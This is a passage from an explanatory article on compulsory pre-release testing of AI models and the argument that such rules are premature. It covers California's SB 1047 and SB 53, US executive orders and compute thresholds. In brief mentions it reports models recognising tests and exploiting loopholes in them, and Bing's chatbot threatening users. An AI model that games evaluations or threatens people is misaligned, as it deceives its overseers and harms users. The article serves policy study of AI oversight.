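# Compulsory Stress Testing of AI Systems Before Release, and the Argument That Such Rules Come Too Early

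## What a pre-release testing requirement asks for

A pre-release testing requirement obliges the developer of an AI system to test it, or let someone else test it, before giving other people access. The European Union, China and a few American states have rules of roughly this kind, and the US federal government runs a voluntary programme that serves some of the same purposes. Supporters want to find dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before the public can use them. Critics answer that the science of testing is immature, and that rules passed now will be vague, restrictive and hard to undo.

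Suppose a company has just trained a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, and plans to release it in three weeks. The law where it operates requires "testing before release" without further detail. That could mean running a few hundred questions through the model over a weekend and filing the answers, or hiring biologists and professional hackers to attack it for two months. The company also can't tell whether the requirement applies to the model or the chatbot, or whether a bad result means it has to cancel the launch.

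### What the developer has to test

Pre-deployment testing is any testing of an AI model or system before its release to the public or its first use. A rule that requires it has to define release carefully, because outside testers need the model before the public gets it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify, copy or combine it with other software. The law makes an exception when the third party has the model mainly to evaluate it, so giving a model to an outside tester doesn't count as deploying it.

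A stress test is a narrower kind of test that puts a system under severe or hostile conditions to see whether and how it fails. The term comes from engineering and banking. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose compulsory testing of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and compare it to bank stress tests and car crash tests. Their test would check whether an agent stays controllable and within set limits on its independence under adversarial conditions. A benchmark in which the model answers fixed questions and nobody tries to make it fail is not a stress test, though it may be a good pre-deployment test.

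Red teaming is one way to test a system under hostile conditions. People or other AI systems act as adversaries and try to produce harmful behaviour. The definition in President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, is very broad, ranging from discriminatory output to deliberate misuse. Under this definition, a team can red-team a chatbot by spending a week trying to get it to produce insults or a week testing it on nerve agents.

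A covered model is one that a law or framework applies to. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations), including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can calculate both figures before it does any testing.

What a test result means also depends on whether the test covers a model or a product built on it. The 2023 order treated a model as a component, and a system as any software, hardware or tool that runs partly on AI. The same model might be used in a homework helper with strict filters and in a coding agent that can run commands on a company's servers. A test of the model alone can miss what the agent's tools add, and a test of the homework helper reveals little about the agent. A rule that covers only the model leaves out the tools, while covering every product makes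 developers repeat much the same test dozens of times.

The other distinction is between what a system can do and whether its safeguards hold. A model may be able to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen and still refuse nearly every request to do so. A capability test should flag that model, even though a safeguard test should pass it. How much weight each result deserves depends on how the model is released. The refusals and filters stay in place if users reach the model only through the company's website, but other people can train the refusals away if the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Biden's order focused on capability and counted a model as having dangerous abilities even if it reached users with safeguards. The California Legislature required large developers to describe how they set and assess capability thresholds and, as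 a separate item, how they apply mitigations.

### Five strengths of obligation

"Must be tested" can mean anything from a publishing duty to a ban on release without permission. In rising order of strength, a rule can tell developers to do the following:

1. Publish what you test. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, with the results, no later than the day of release.
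2. Test yourself. The EU AI Act makes developers of the largest general-purpose models evaluate them, and an internal evaluation will do, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine such frameworks.
3. Be tested by an outsider. Illinois's S.B. 315, in the same comparison, makes third-party evaluation a hard obligation.
4. Give the government access. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as the Federal Register printed it, provides for this in voluntary form, with access for up to 30 days.
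5. Obtain approval before release, also called pre-clearance or licensing. China's registration process has become a licensing regime with a government veto, in the account of the James Madison Institute, which opposes government vetting of models in the United States.

SB 53 is a disclosure rule that specifies no test or passing result. But a large developer must comply with the safety framework it has published, and may not make materially false statements about doing so. A company that promises a particular test therefore has to run it. This duty is limited because the company writes its own framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

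Access rules and pre-clearance rules both let officials examine a model before its public release, but they differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under an access rule, the developer may release the model on schedule whatever the tests found, while under pre-clearance the developer must wait for approval. A power to block falls between the two, because the developer may release the model unless the government intervenes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reported that US senators were negotiating a bill of this type in September 2026. Under the bill, a company could challenge a block in federal court.

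A rule may constrain developers more or less in practice than its text requires. The June 2026 order is voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet later that month, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the federal government had vetted, under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

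Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected governments to proceed in stages. Companies would first share their own test results, then independent bodies would run the tests, and then regulators would decide whether to authorise release. American states other than Illinois have not moved far through these stages. Legislators removed third-party testing from drafts of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before the final text, and CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed while milder ones became law.

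Three testing bodies come up often in this subject. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and has pre-release evaluation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work for the British government. METR, an American non-profit, measures what AI models can do on their own and reviews developers' claims about risk.

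### Six parts of a complete rule

Whatever its strength, a complete rule has to specify six things: its scope, the test, the tester, the deadline, the consequence of a bad result, and a way to revise all of these. An invented rule can do it in one sentence:

> Before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer must give CAISI up to 30 days to test whether the model substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon. If it does, the developer may not release the model until added safeguards pass a second test. CAISI must review the threshold and the test every year.

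Strike out any one part and the rule can fail in either direction, depending on who gets to fill the gap.

| Part | In the sample rule | If blank, how the rule becomes restrictive | If blank, how the rule becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than 10^26 FLOP | A student's small model needs a test too | Each developer decides that its own model falls outside |
| Test | Help to a novice making a biological weapon | The tester can keep adding subjects | Five easy questions satisfy the law |
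| Tester | CAISI | Nobody has authority to sign off, so nobody can release | The developer marks its own work |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days | The review outlasts the model's commercial life | The developer hands the model over the night before launch |
| Consequence | No release until safeguards pass a second test | Officials treat any poor score as a ban | The developer publishes the poor score and launches anyway |
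| Revision | Yearly review | Cheaper computing pulls ordinary models over the threshold | Small, efficient models with the same abilities stay under it |

Even the full sentence leaves "substantial help" undefined. The test is incomplete until CAISI supplies a number, or at least a method for reaching one.

Real rules have such gaps. The 2023 order left the content of red teaming to guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, had not yet written. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any" red teaming they had done on a few listed subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, so a company that had done none had no results to report.

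The 2026 order applies to any "covered frontier model", but leaves the National Security Agency to decide which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their skill at cyberattack. The law firm Linklaters (2026) warned its clients that developers may not learn where the threshold is until the agency has ruled on their model. The White House finished the accompanying framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of covered models among the unknowns. Whether a developer submits every model out of caution or takes the risk of submitting none, it cannot show that it read the rule correctly.

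Drafters argue over the deadline. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, an earlier draft of the 2026 order had a 90-day review, and industry leaders reportedly pressed for 14 days. The final order allows "up to 30 days" but sets no minimum, so one day of access would fit the wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the review may be too short to identify the risks, that major developers may decline to take part, and that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow.

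A testing requirement can give the regulator options besides allowing or prohibiting release. Under Belfield's scheme, a dissatisfied regulator could order more tests, stronger safeguards at release or further training of the model. SB 53 attaches no consequence to a bad result. The developer must report the result but decides for itself whether to release the model.

### From the 2023 order to the return of review

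The first federal requirement in this field came from President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers report the results of their red-team tests. It applied at first to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, and it set no passing grade and no waiting period. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the White House confirmed in *House Document 119-28* (2025). In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human direction, and the White House began to consider making government review before release compulsory. The order that Trump signed on 2 June kept review voluntary, but NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking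 voluntary review of new models* (2026) still called it "a shift from the administration's hands-off approach". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the government benchmark the order calls for is groundwork that a compulsory regime would need.

### Two meanings of "test first"

People on both sides of this debate say "test first", but they can mean different things. Some mean that developers should have a duty to test a model before releasing it. Others are advising legislators to try out the tests, and learn what the tests can detect, before writing a law that depends on them. The two are compatible in principle, but people often cite the advice to legislators as the reason for not imposing the duty yet.

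SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to outside audit, before release, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but stressed what a California Assembly analysis calls the evidence dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes this dilemma as a choice between acting so early that ineffective policies become entrenched and acting so late that society is exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, as a way to ease the dilemma, because developers disclose what they find and later laws can draw on that evidence.

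The weakest of the five obligations on developers therefore also serves as an experiment for legislators, though a limited one, because developers choose the tests. If no developer tests for a particular danger, the reports will include nothing about it, and legislators could easily mistake that omission for evidence that the danger is absent.

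## Is it too early to make testing compulsory?

A legislature that begins with disclosure assumes it has time to learn before it needs to require more. Critics of compulsory testing agree. They usually make their argument in pieces, but in full it runs like this:

1. Current tests are not valid measures. A model's score is a poor guide to what the model will do once people use it.
2. A law passed now would fix today's tests in place while models keep changing.
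3. If legislators use general language instead, developers can't tell what the law requires, so they do more than they need to or withhold products.
4. Legislatures seldom repeal laws, so a mistake made now will last.
5. Legislators should therefore wait, or require less.

The second and third premises can't both apply in full to the same rule. Drafters can choose, to some extent, between a law that names its tests and will become outdated and one that leaves the tests open and will be vague.

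### The case for waiting

The most careful version of the argument that testing rules come too early is in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written in late 2023 by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, a Stanford group of lawyers and computer scientists. They looked at rules on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and asked whether engineers know how to do what each rule requires and whether the government has the people to run it.

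Licensing is poorly suited to general-purpose models. A crash test works because engineers know how cars crash and can stage a typical accident. A general-purpose model has no typical use when its developer finishes training it, so the licensing authority has to choose a pass mark without knowing whether the model will tutor children or run a company's servers. Developers also change their models often, sometimes to repair a fault. Requiring a new licence for every change would delay these repairs, while exempting most changes could leave people using a model that differs from the one that passed.

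Later evidence supports the doubts about validity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Tests often overstate usefulness because real tasks are messier than test questions. They can also understate danger because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Narrower systems have similar problems. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

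Standards bodies are also slow, which makes it risky to write a test into law. Guha and colleagues give the example of fingerprints. The FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology began research on automated matching in 1967, and a standard for fingerprint ridges came out in 1986. American airports and visa offices did not all collect ten prints until 2008. AI changes much faster. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from those that take a human under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. A regulator that tested agents on ten-minute tasks would have needed a new test by the end of that year.

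New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools without clearly defining what an audit had to contain. The law was to take effect in January 2023, but so many people asked about the requirements that the city postponed enforcement twice. The final rule, published in April, named the statistics to report, and the city set enforcement for July. Guha and colleagues treat this as a warning and note that people went on disagreeing about the details. But the delay lasted about six months, and the city did produce a definition, which it might never have done without a law to enforce.

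Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the case for waiting more bluntly. He wrote in 2024 that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as an example of the view it opposes. A 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics took a softer position, calling for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for rules that commit a government to little.

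It is fair to ask about marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI systems add beyond existing sources of information. In a widely reported MIT exercise, students with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic, and got worrying answers. The Stanford group then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Neither exercise tested whether anyone could do the laboratory work, which is what a legislator would most like to know.

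The claim that laws are hard to undo has the least support. President Trump revoked the 2023 federal order less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it, and the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. Statutes are harder to reverse than orders. A licensing law could also become entrenched, because large companies can absorb its costs more easily than small rivals and would then have a reason to defend it. But the absence of a law can also be hard to change. Guha and colleagues point out that Congress had spent a decade on privacy and platform legislation and passed nothing comprehensive.

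They still want governments to act, and recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, and independent audits under a supervisory board like the one that inspects American accounting firms. They object to heavy rules that nobody can yet administer, so they belong with those who would require less.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

The problem of timing is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could change its course cheaply but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British Royal Commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw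 up from untarred roads.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this, so he advised governments that have to act in ignorance to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy and inexpensive to correct. For a testing rule, that means asking whether a bad law or a bad release would be harder to reverse. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a chatbot on its own website can withdraw the chatbot the same day, but as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. The case for compulsory testing is therefore stronger for open-weight releases than for hosted ones, even if the two models are identical and the test is equally crude.

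The evidence dilemma is the choice governments face between acting too early and acting too late. Collingridge worried mainly that technologies would become entrenched, while Bengio and colleagues worry that ineffective rules will also become entrenched. They attribute the dilemma to AI capabilities changing faster than evidence about their effects can be collected.

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable pre-release testing became harder in 2025, and they list this among the year's main developments. This doesn't support the argument for waiting, which assumes that knowledge will improve with time. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies found these tests informative enough to act on, even though the tests were far from valid measures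 of real-world risk.

### What waiting costs, and who has the evidence

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill's co-sponsors objected that delay was also risky. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a California Senate press release that experts had warned of catastrophic threats that "may materialize quickly". A government that waits for proof also needs time afterwards to pass a law and hire staff. California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026, almost two years after Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047.

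Casper and colleagues argue that demanding proof of harm before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence and have reasons to keep it to themselves. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers they notice, because those records may later be used against them in court. A company with no duty to test therefore has a legal reason not to look too hard for dangers, and a legislature that asks for evidence may find that little has been recorded.

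Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing a ban but makes a label more urgent, because the label supplies information. They list 15 process rules that governments could pass immediately, including internal risk assessments, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one as of February 2025, a government AI institute.

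Many testing rules combine process and substantive requirements. A rule that developers must test a model for biological risk and publish the result is a process rule, but it becomes substantive if it also bars them from releasing a model that fails. A legislator who accepts the distinction could pass the testing and publication requirements now and hold back the bar on release.

The history of accounting supports making tests compulsory before standards are settled, although Guha and colleagues use it to show how slowly standards form. Financial audits date from the mid-nineteenth century, but American accounting had no uniform standards until federal regulators made audits compulsory for public companies after the crash of 1929. The first official standard-setting body followed in 1938–39. The audit requirement came before the agreed standards and probably sped up their development.

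The academics who had asked for a high standard of evidence have also moved in this direction. All seventeen, with three more authors, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science* in 2025. They argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Their earlier essay had called for evaluation and red teaming but, as Casper and colleagues complained, gave regulators no particular role in either.

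The case for process rules is weaker for testing than for registration. Casper and colleagues call the downside of making developers register large models practically negligible, because it amounts to some companies doing paperwork that nobody intended them to do. That may be true of registration, but a serious biological evaluation takes specialists and time. Process rules also produce evidence only if someone enforces them. Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials, whose sponsors must report their results to a federal database. Almost 55% of the trials in its sample had broken the reporting rules, and officials had been reluctant to impose penalties.

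Each side also cites a historical case that supports its view. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Guha and colleagues open with the panic of 2010, when a synthetic life form led people to fear home-made pathogens, but the predicted disasters did not follow. Both groups chose their cases with hindsight, which legislators deciding about AI don't have.

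In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would reduce the harm that testing any one model can prevent. But they think slow institutions can change. They ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, while others argue over whether clinical trials will hold back AI's medical benefits. People drafting rules for AI testing could likewise ask how to make model reviews faster and more efficient.

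### The choice as an inequality

Suppose a government can pass a testing rule now, or wait two years and decide then. Passing it now is worthwhile if

p × e × H > C + D + q × K

The left side is the expected harm averted:

- p is the chance that, during the two years, a developer would release a model that causes a catastrophe.
- e is the chance that the rule prevents it.
- H is the size of the harm.

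The right side is what the rule costs:

- C is the cost of compliance.
- D is what users lose because useful models arrive later.
- q is the chance that the rule is wrong and legislators fail to correct it.
- K is the cost of living with the wrong rule.

If tests are invalid, e is small. It could even be negative if a bad test reassures people about a model they would otherwise have watched. If duties are vague, C and D grow as developers over-comply or hold products back. If laws are hard to repeal, q and K grow.

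The figures in the table are invented to show how the comparison works. In the starting case, p is 1%, e is 20% and H is $100 billion, so the rule averts $200 million of expected harm. Compliance costs $40 million and delay costs $60 million. There is also a 30% chance of a lasting mistake that would cost $500 million.

| Case | Expected harm averted | Compliance and delay | Expected lock-in cost | Better choice |
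|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200m | $100m | $150m | Wait |
| Better test (e rises to 30%) | $300m | $100m | $150m | Pass the rule |
| Expiry date (q falls to 10%) | $200m | $100m | $50m | Pass the rule |
| Rival models offer the same dangerous ability (e falls to 10%) | $100m | $100m | $150m | Wait |
| Disclosure only (e is 5%, q is 10%, K is $100m) | $50m | $20m | $10m | Pass the rule |

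The answer reverses when e rises above 25% or q falls below 20%, and a drafter can influence both. It depends even more on p, which nobody knows and a drafter can't influence. If p is 10%, the full rule averts $2 billion of expected harm and is easily justified. If p is 0.1%, even the disclosure rule costs more than it saves. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, objected to estimates of the risk from human-level AI because no past data exist to calibrate them, and the same objection applies to estimates of p. A legislature can therefore use the inequality to see which features of a rule are worth arguing about, but not to decide whether to act.

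It also leaves out what officials can learn from a rule. If officials learned from two years of disclosure how to raise e from 20% to 30% in a later, stricter rule, that rule would go from not worth passing to a net gain of $50 million. What they learned would then be worth more than the disclosure rule's own net gain of $20 million. But it would be worth nothing if developers left the important dangers out of their reports.

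### What SB 1047 would have required

California tried both a testing law and a disclosure law within two years. The first was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to include a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to evaluate whether the model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and explain how the tests accounted for changes people might make to the model after training.

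The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a barely supervised model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is a version of Casado's marginal-risk test.

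SB 1047 would have required developers to record their assessment of these risks before release, and would have barred release if a risk was unreasonable. Developers would have needed annual outside audits from January 2026, and the state Attorney General could have sued them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, stressed in *Guide to SB 1047* that outsiders could have examined and replicated the safety tests.

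### The complaints of vagueness

In May 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation's *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* set out the main free-market objections to an early draft of the bill. The draft covered models above a compute threshold, as well as smaller ones with "similar" performance, and left regulators to decide what counted as similar. Developers could avoid some duties by certifying a model's safety under penalty of perjury, but they had to do so before training, when they could not know what the model would be able to do. The shutdown duty seemed to apply to every copy of a model, which would have made publishing the weights impossible.

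Other terms were just as open to interpretation. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a draft counted a capability as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. The "guidance" relevant to developers included industry best practices, but the industry had few settled ones at the time. A cautious company could have read that as a duty to match its most careful competitor.

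The Foundation did not object to testing itself. It said the bill would have been "perfectly sensible" if it had introduced only testing and reporting for the largest models.

Legislators addressed much of this criticism. They amended the bill ten times, and the final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with expensive modifications of them. It no longer covered other models for having similar performance. According to the California Assembly, amendments proposed in an Assembly committee removed the early exemption. In the final text, the shutdown duty applied only to models that the developer controlled.

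The bill kept the phrases "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk." Courts routinely apply such phrases in negligence cases, but none had applied them to the release of a language model. The Legislature accepted some uncertainty about developers' duties to avoid fixing 2024's tests in law. Each developer would choose its own tests and review its protocol every year, and a state agency would update the definition of a covered model annually.

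### The veto and the expert report

The bill passed at the end of August 2024, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to its scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI capabilities were actually developing.

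When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He did not say that the tests were immature or that developers could not understand their duties. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill would mostly have required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

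Newsom then turned to a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended public disclosure by developers, third-party risk assessment, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It also found that evidence of some severe risks, including help to novices with biological weapons, had grown in the preceding months. Cuéllar had co-written the Stanford paper on feasibility, and all three leaders co-wrote the *Science* article, so the state took its advice largely from people who had urged caution about heavy regulation.

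SB 53 followed in September 2025. The California Assembly called a draft of it a "light-touch approach" that put the report's recommendations into law. Developers had to explain "whether and how" they handled catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply by disclosing that it did little.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers |
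| Duty to test | Yes, by a procedure the developer chooses | Only as far as the developer's own plan promises |
| Bar on release | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Updating which models it covers | A state agency, by regulation | A state department recommends, the Legislature decides |

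### Whether California vindicates the argument

Critics can fairly say that SB 53, the narrower bill, became law and the broader SB 1047 didn't. But that shows more about what a governor would sign than about timing, because hardly anything that made SB 1047 premature in 2024 had changed by 2025. Tests had not become more valid, and Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing had become harder. Newsom had objected to a threshold based on size, yet SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added company revenue, a second measure of size.

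Several of the complaints about vagueness were about drafting, and legislators dealt with the worst of them by amending SB 1047 between May and August 2024, without waiting for the science to advance. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can check the prediction that developers would over-comply or withhold products, or say whether its tests would have caught a dangerous model.

SB 53 is closer to the advice to impose lighter requirements than to the advice to wait. It largely matches what Casper and colleagues recommended, which was to pass process rules while the evidence was still thin. But it leaves out the outside assessments that they and the California experts wanted. According to the California Assembly, late amendments also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm. This reduces the burden on developers but removes some near misses from the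 record. To escape the evidence dilemma, legislators need evidence that a danger is real before anyone gets hurt, and near misses can provide it.

### Middle courses

California started with disclosure, and there are ways to get more evidence from that approach. Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could make developers register their pre-release tests, including the data and metrics they plan to use, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. A developer that registers its tests before running them can't quietly drop the ones that go badly. The rule still wouldn't require any particular test or set a pass mark.

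A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under a regulator's supervision before general release, often with a limited number of users and some rules relaxed. Guha and colleagues report that sandboxes for financial technology informed later regulation and improved communication between regulators and companies, and they suggest piloting them before any licensing regime. Sandboxes suit products with a definite job, such as a medical assistant in three hospitals, better than they suit frontier models. A few hundred supervised users are unlikely to include the rare person who wants to build a weapon, and nobody can supervise the use of a model once its developer publishes the weights.

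In a voluntary testbed, developers bring models to a shared facility where specialists try out tests on them, and nobody outside uses the product. CAISI and UK AISI do work of this kind under agreements with developers. Testbeds are good for finding out whether a test works, because developers have less reason to game a test when a bad result doesn't automatically block a release. But they protect the public less than compulsory testing would, because the most careless developer can stay away. Legislators also learn little from the results if they remain confidential.

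Expiry dates and scheduled reviews address the fear that an early rule will be hard to change later. A rule with an expiry date, or sunset clause, lapses unless legislators renew it, while a rule with a scheduled review continues unless they change it. A sunset clause protects developers from a bad rule that nobody gets round to repealing, but it exposes the public if a good rule lapses during a political deadlock. It may also weaken compliance as the expiry date approaches, since a company has little reason to build a testing team for a requirement that may disappear in six months.

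Reviewers differ in their power to change the rules. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the definition of a covered model by regulation. SB 53 is a lighter law, but its definitions are harder to correct because the Department of Technology can recommend changes but only the Legislature can enact them.

A review date is of little use if nobody has collected anything to review. A drafter can prevent that by writing the evidence into the clause, as in this invented example:

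> This duty expires on 1 January 2030 unless renewed. By 1 March 2029, CAISI must publish the number of models it tested, the cost and delay to each developer, the number of releases that changed because of a test, and every later incident involving a model that had passed.

The cost and delay figures correspond to C and D in the inequality. The changed releases and later incidents give a rough first estimate of e. Some releases will be changed because of false alarms, and some false passes will never be discovered, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

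## Choosing which AI systems must be tested

The counts in that clause depend on which models the rule covers. A drafter can base coverage on the computation that went into a model, the money its developer earns or spends, what the model can do, or what people will use it for, or can leave the choice to an official. Legislators mostly care about what a model can do, but that is hard to know before testing, so the other criteria serve as substitutes that are easier to check.

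### Training compute

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, engineers use the approximation

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text takes about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector could check this against the hardware. If 20,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of that speed, they need about 70 days for the job. The developer has these records, and so does any cloud company that rented it the chips. Everyone else has to estimate.

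This hypothetical model would exceed the European threshold but not the American one. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties, including model evaluation, start at 10^25 FLOP, and its documentation and copyright duties start at 10^23. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26, as does the draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in 2026.

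As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European threshold of 10^25 covered about six times as many models as a threshold of 10^26. CSIS relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI rather than developers' records, so models near either threshold could be misclassified.

Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed the White House a month earlier, is not among the three. Perhaps it used less computation, or perhaps nobody outside Anthropic could estimate the amount. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far less, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. Some of those models had advanced the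 frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as the state laws do, some of the most capable models in the world fall below the laws' main threshold.

Compute thresholds also cover some models needlessly. A developer that trains wastefully can spend 10^26 operations on a model no better than last year's.

### Why compute predicts less than it used to

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that frontier AI laws assume that more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, produces more capable models. Developers were already turning to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how they applied large amounts of it to existing pretrained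 models instead of scaling up pretraining much further. This produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, which were much better at hard mathematics and programming. California also counts the operations used in this later training, but capability no longer rises in step with the total.

Epoch AI points out that better software also lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take 10^25 in just over two years, and a fixed American threshold would not cover new models trained with that smaller amount.

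Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes the count of training operations even less informative. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability, but its own training may take few operations. A legislature could count the larger model's operations too, but the small model's developer may not know that number, particularly if the larger model belongs to a competitor.

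Finally, a model can do more computation when someone uses it, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. On many reasoning tests, a hundredfold increase in this computation has raised scores from about 20% to about 80%. Training thresholds don't count this computation, so a customer with a large budget may get a model to show abilities that no one would have expected from its training total.

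Compute still has one advantage over any test of ability. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, so officials can prepare for a review months ahead. This makes compute useful for deciding which models should get an initial review, even if it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

### Revenue and training cost

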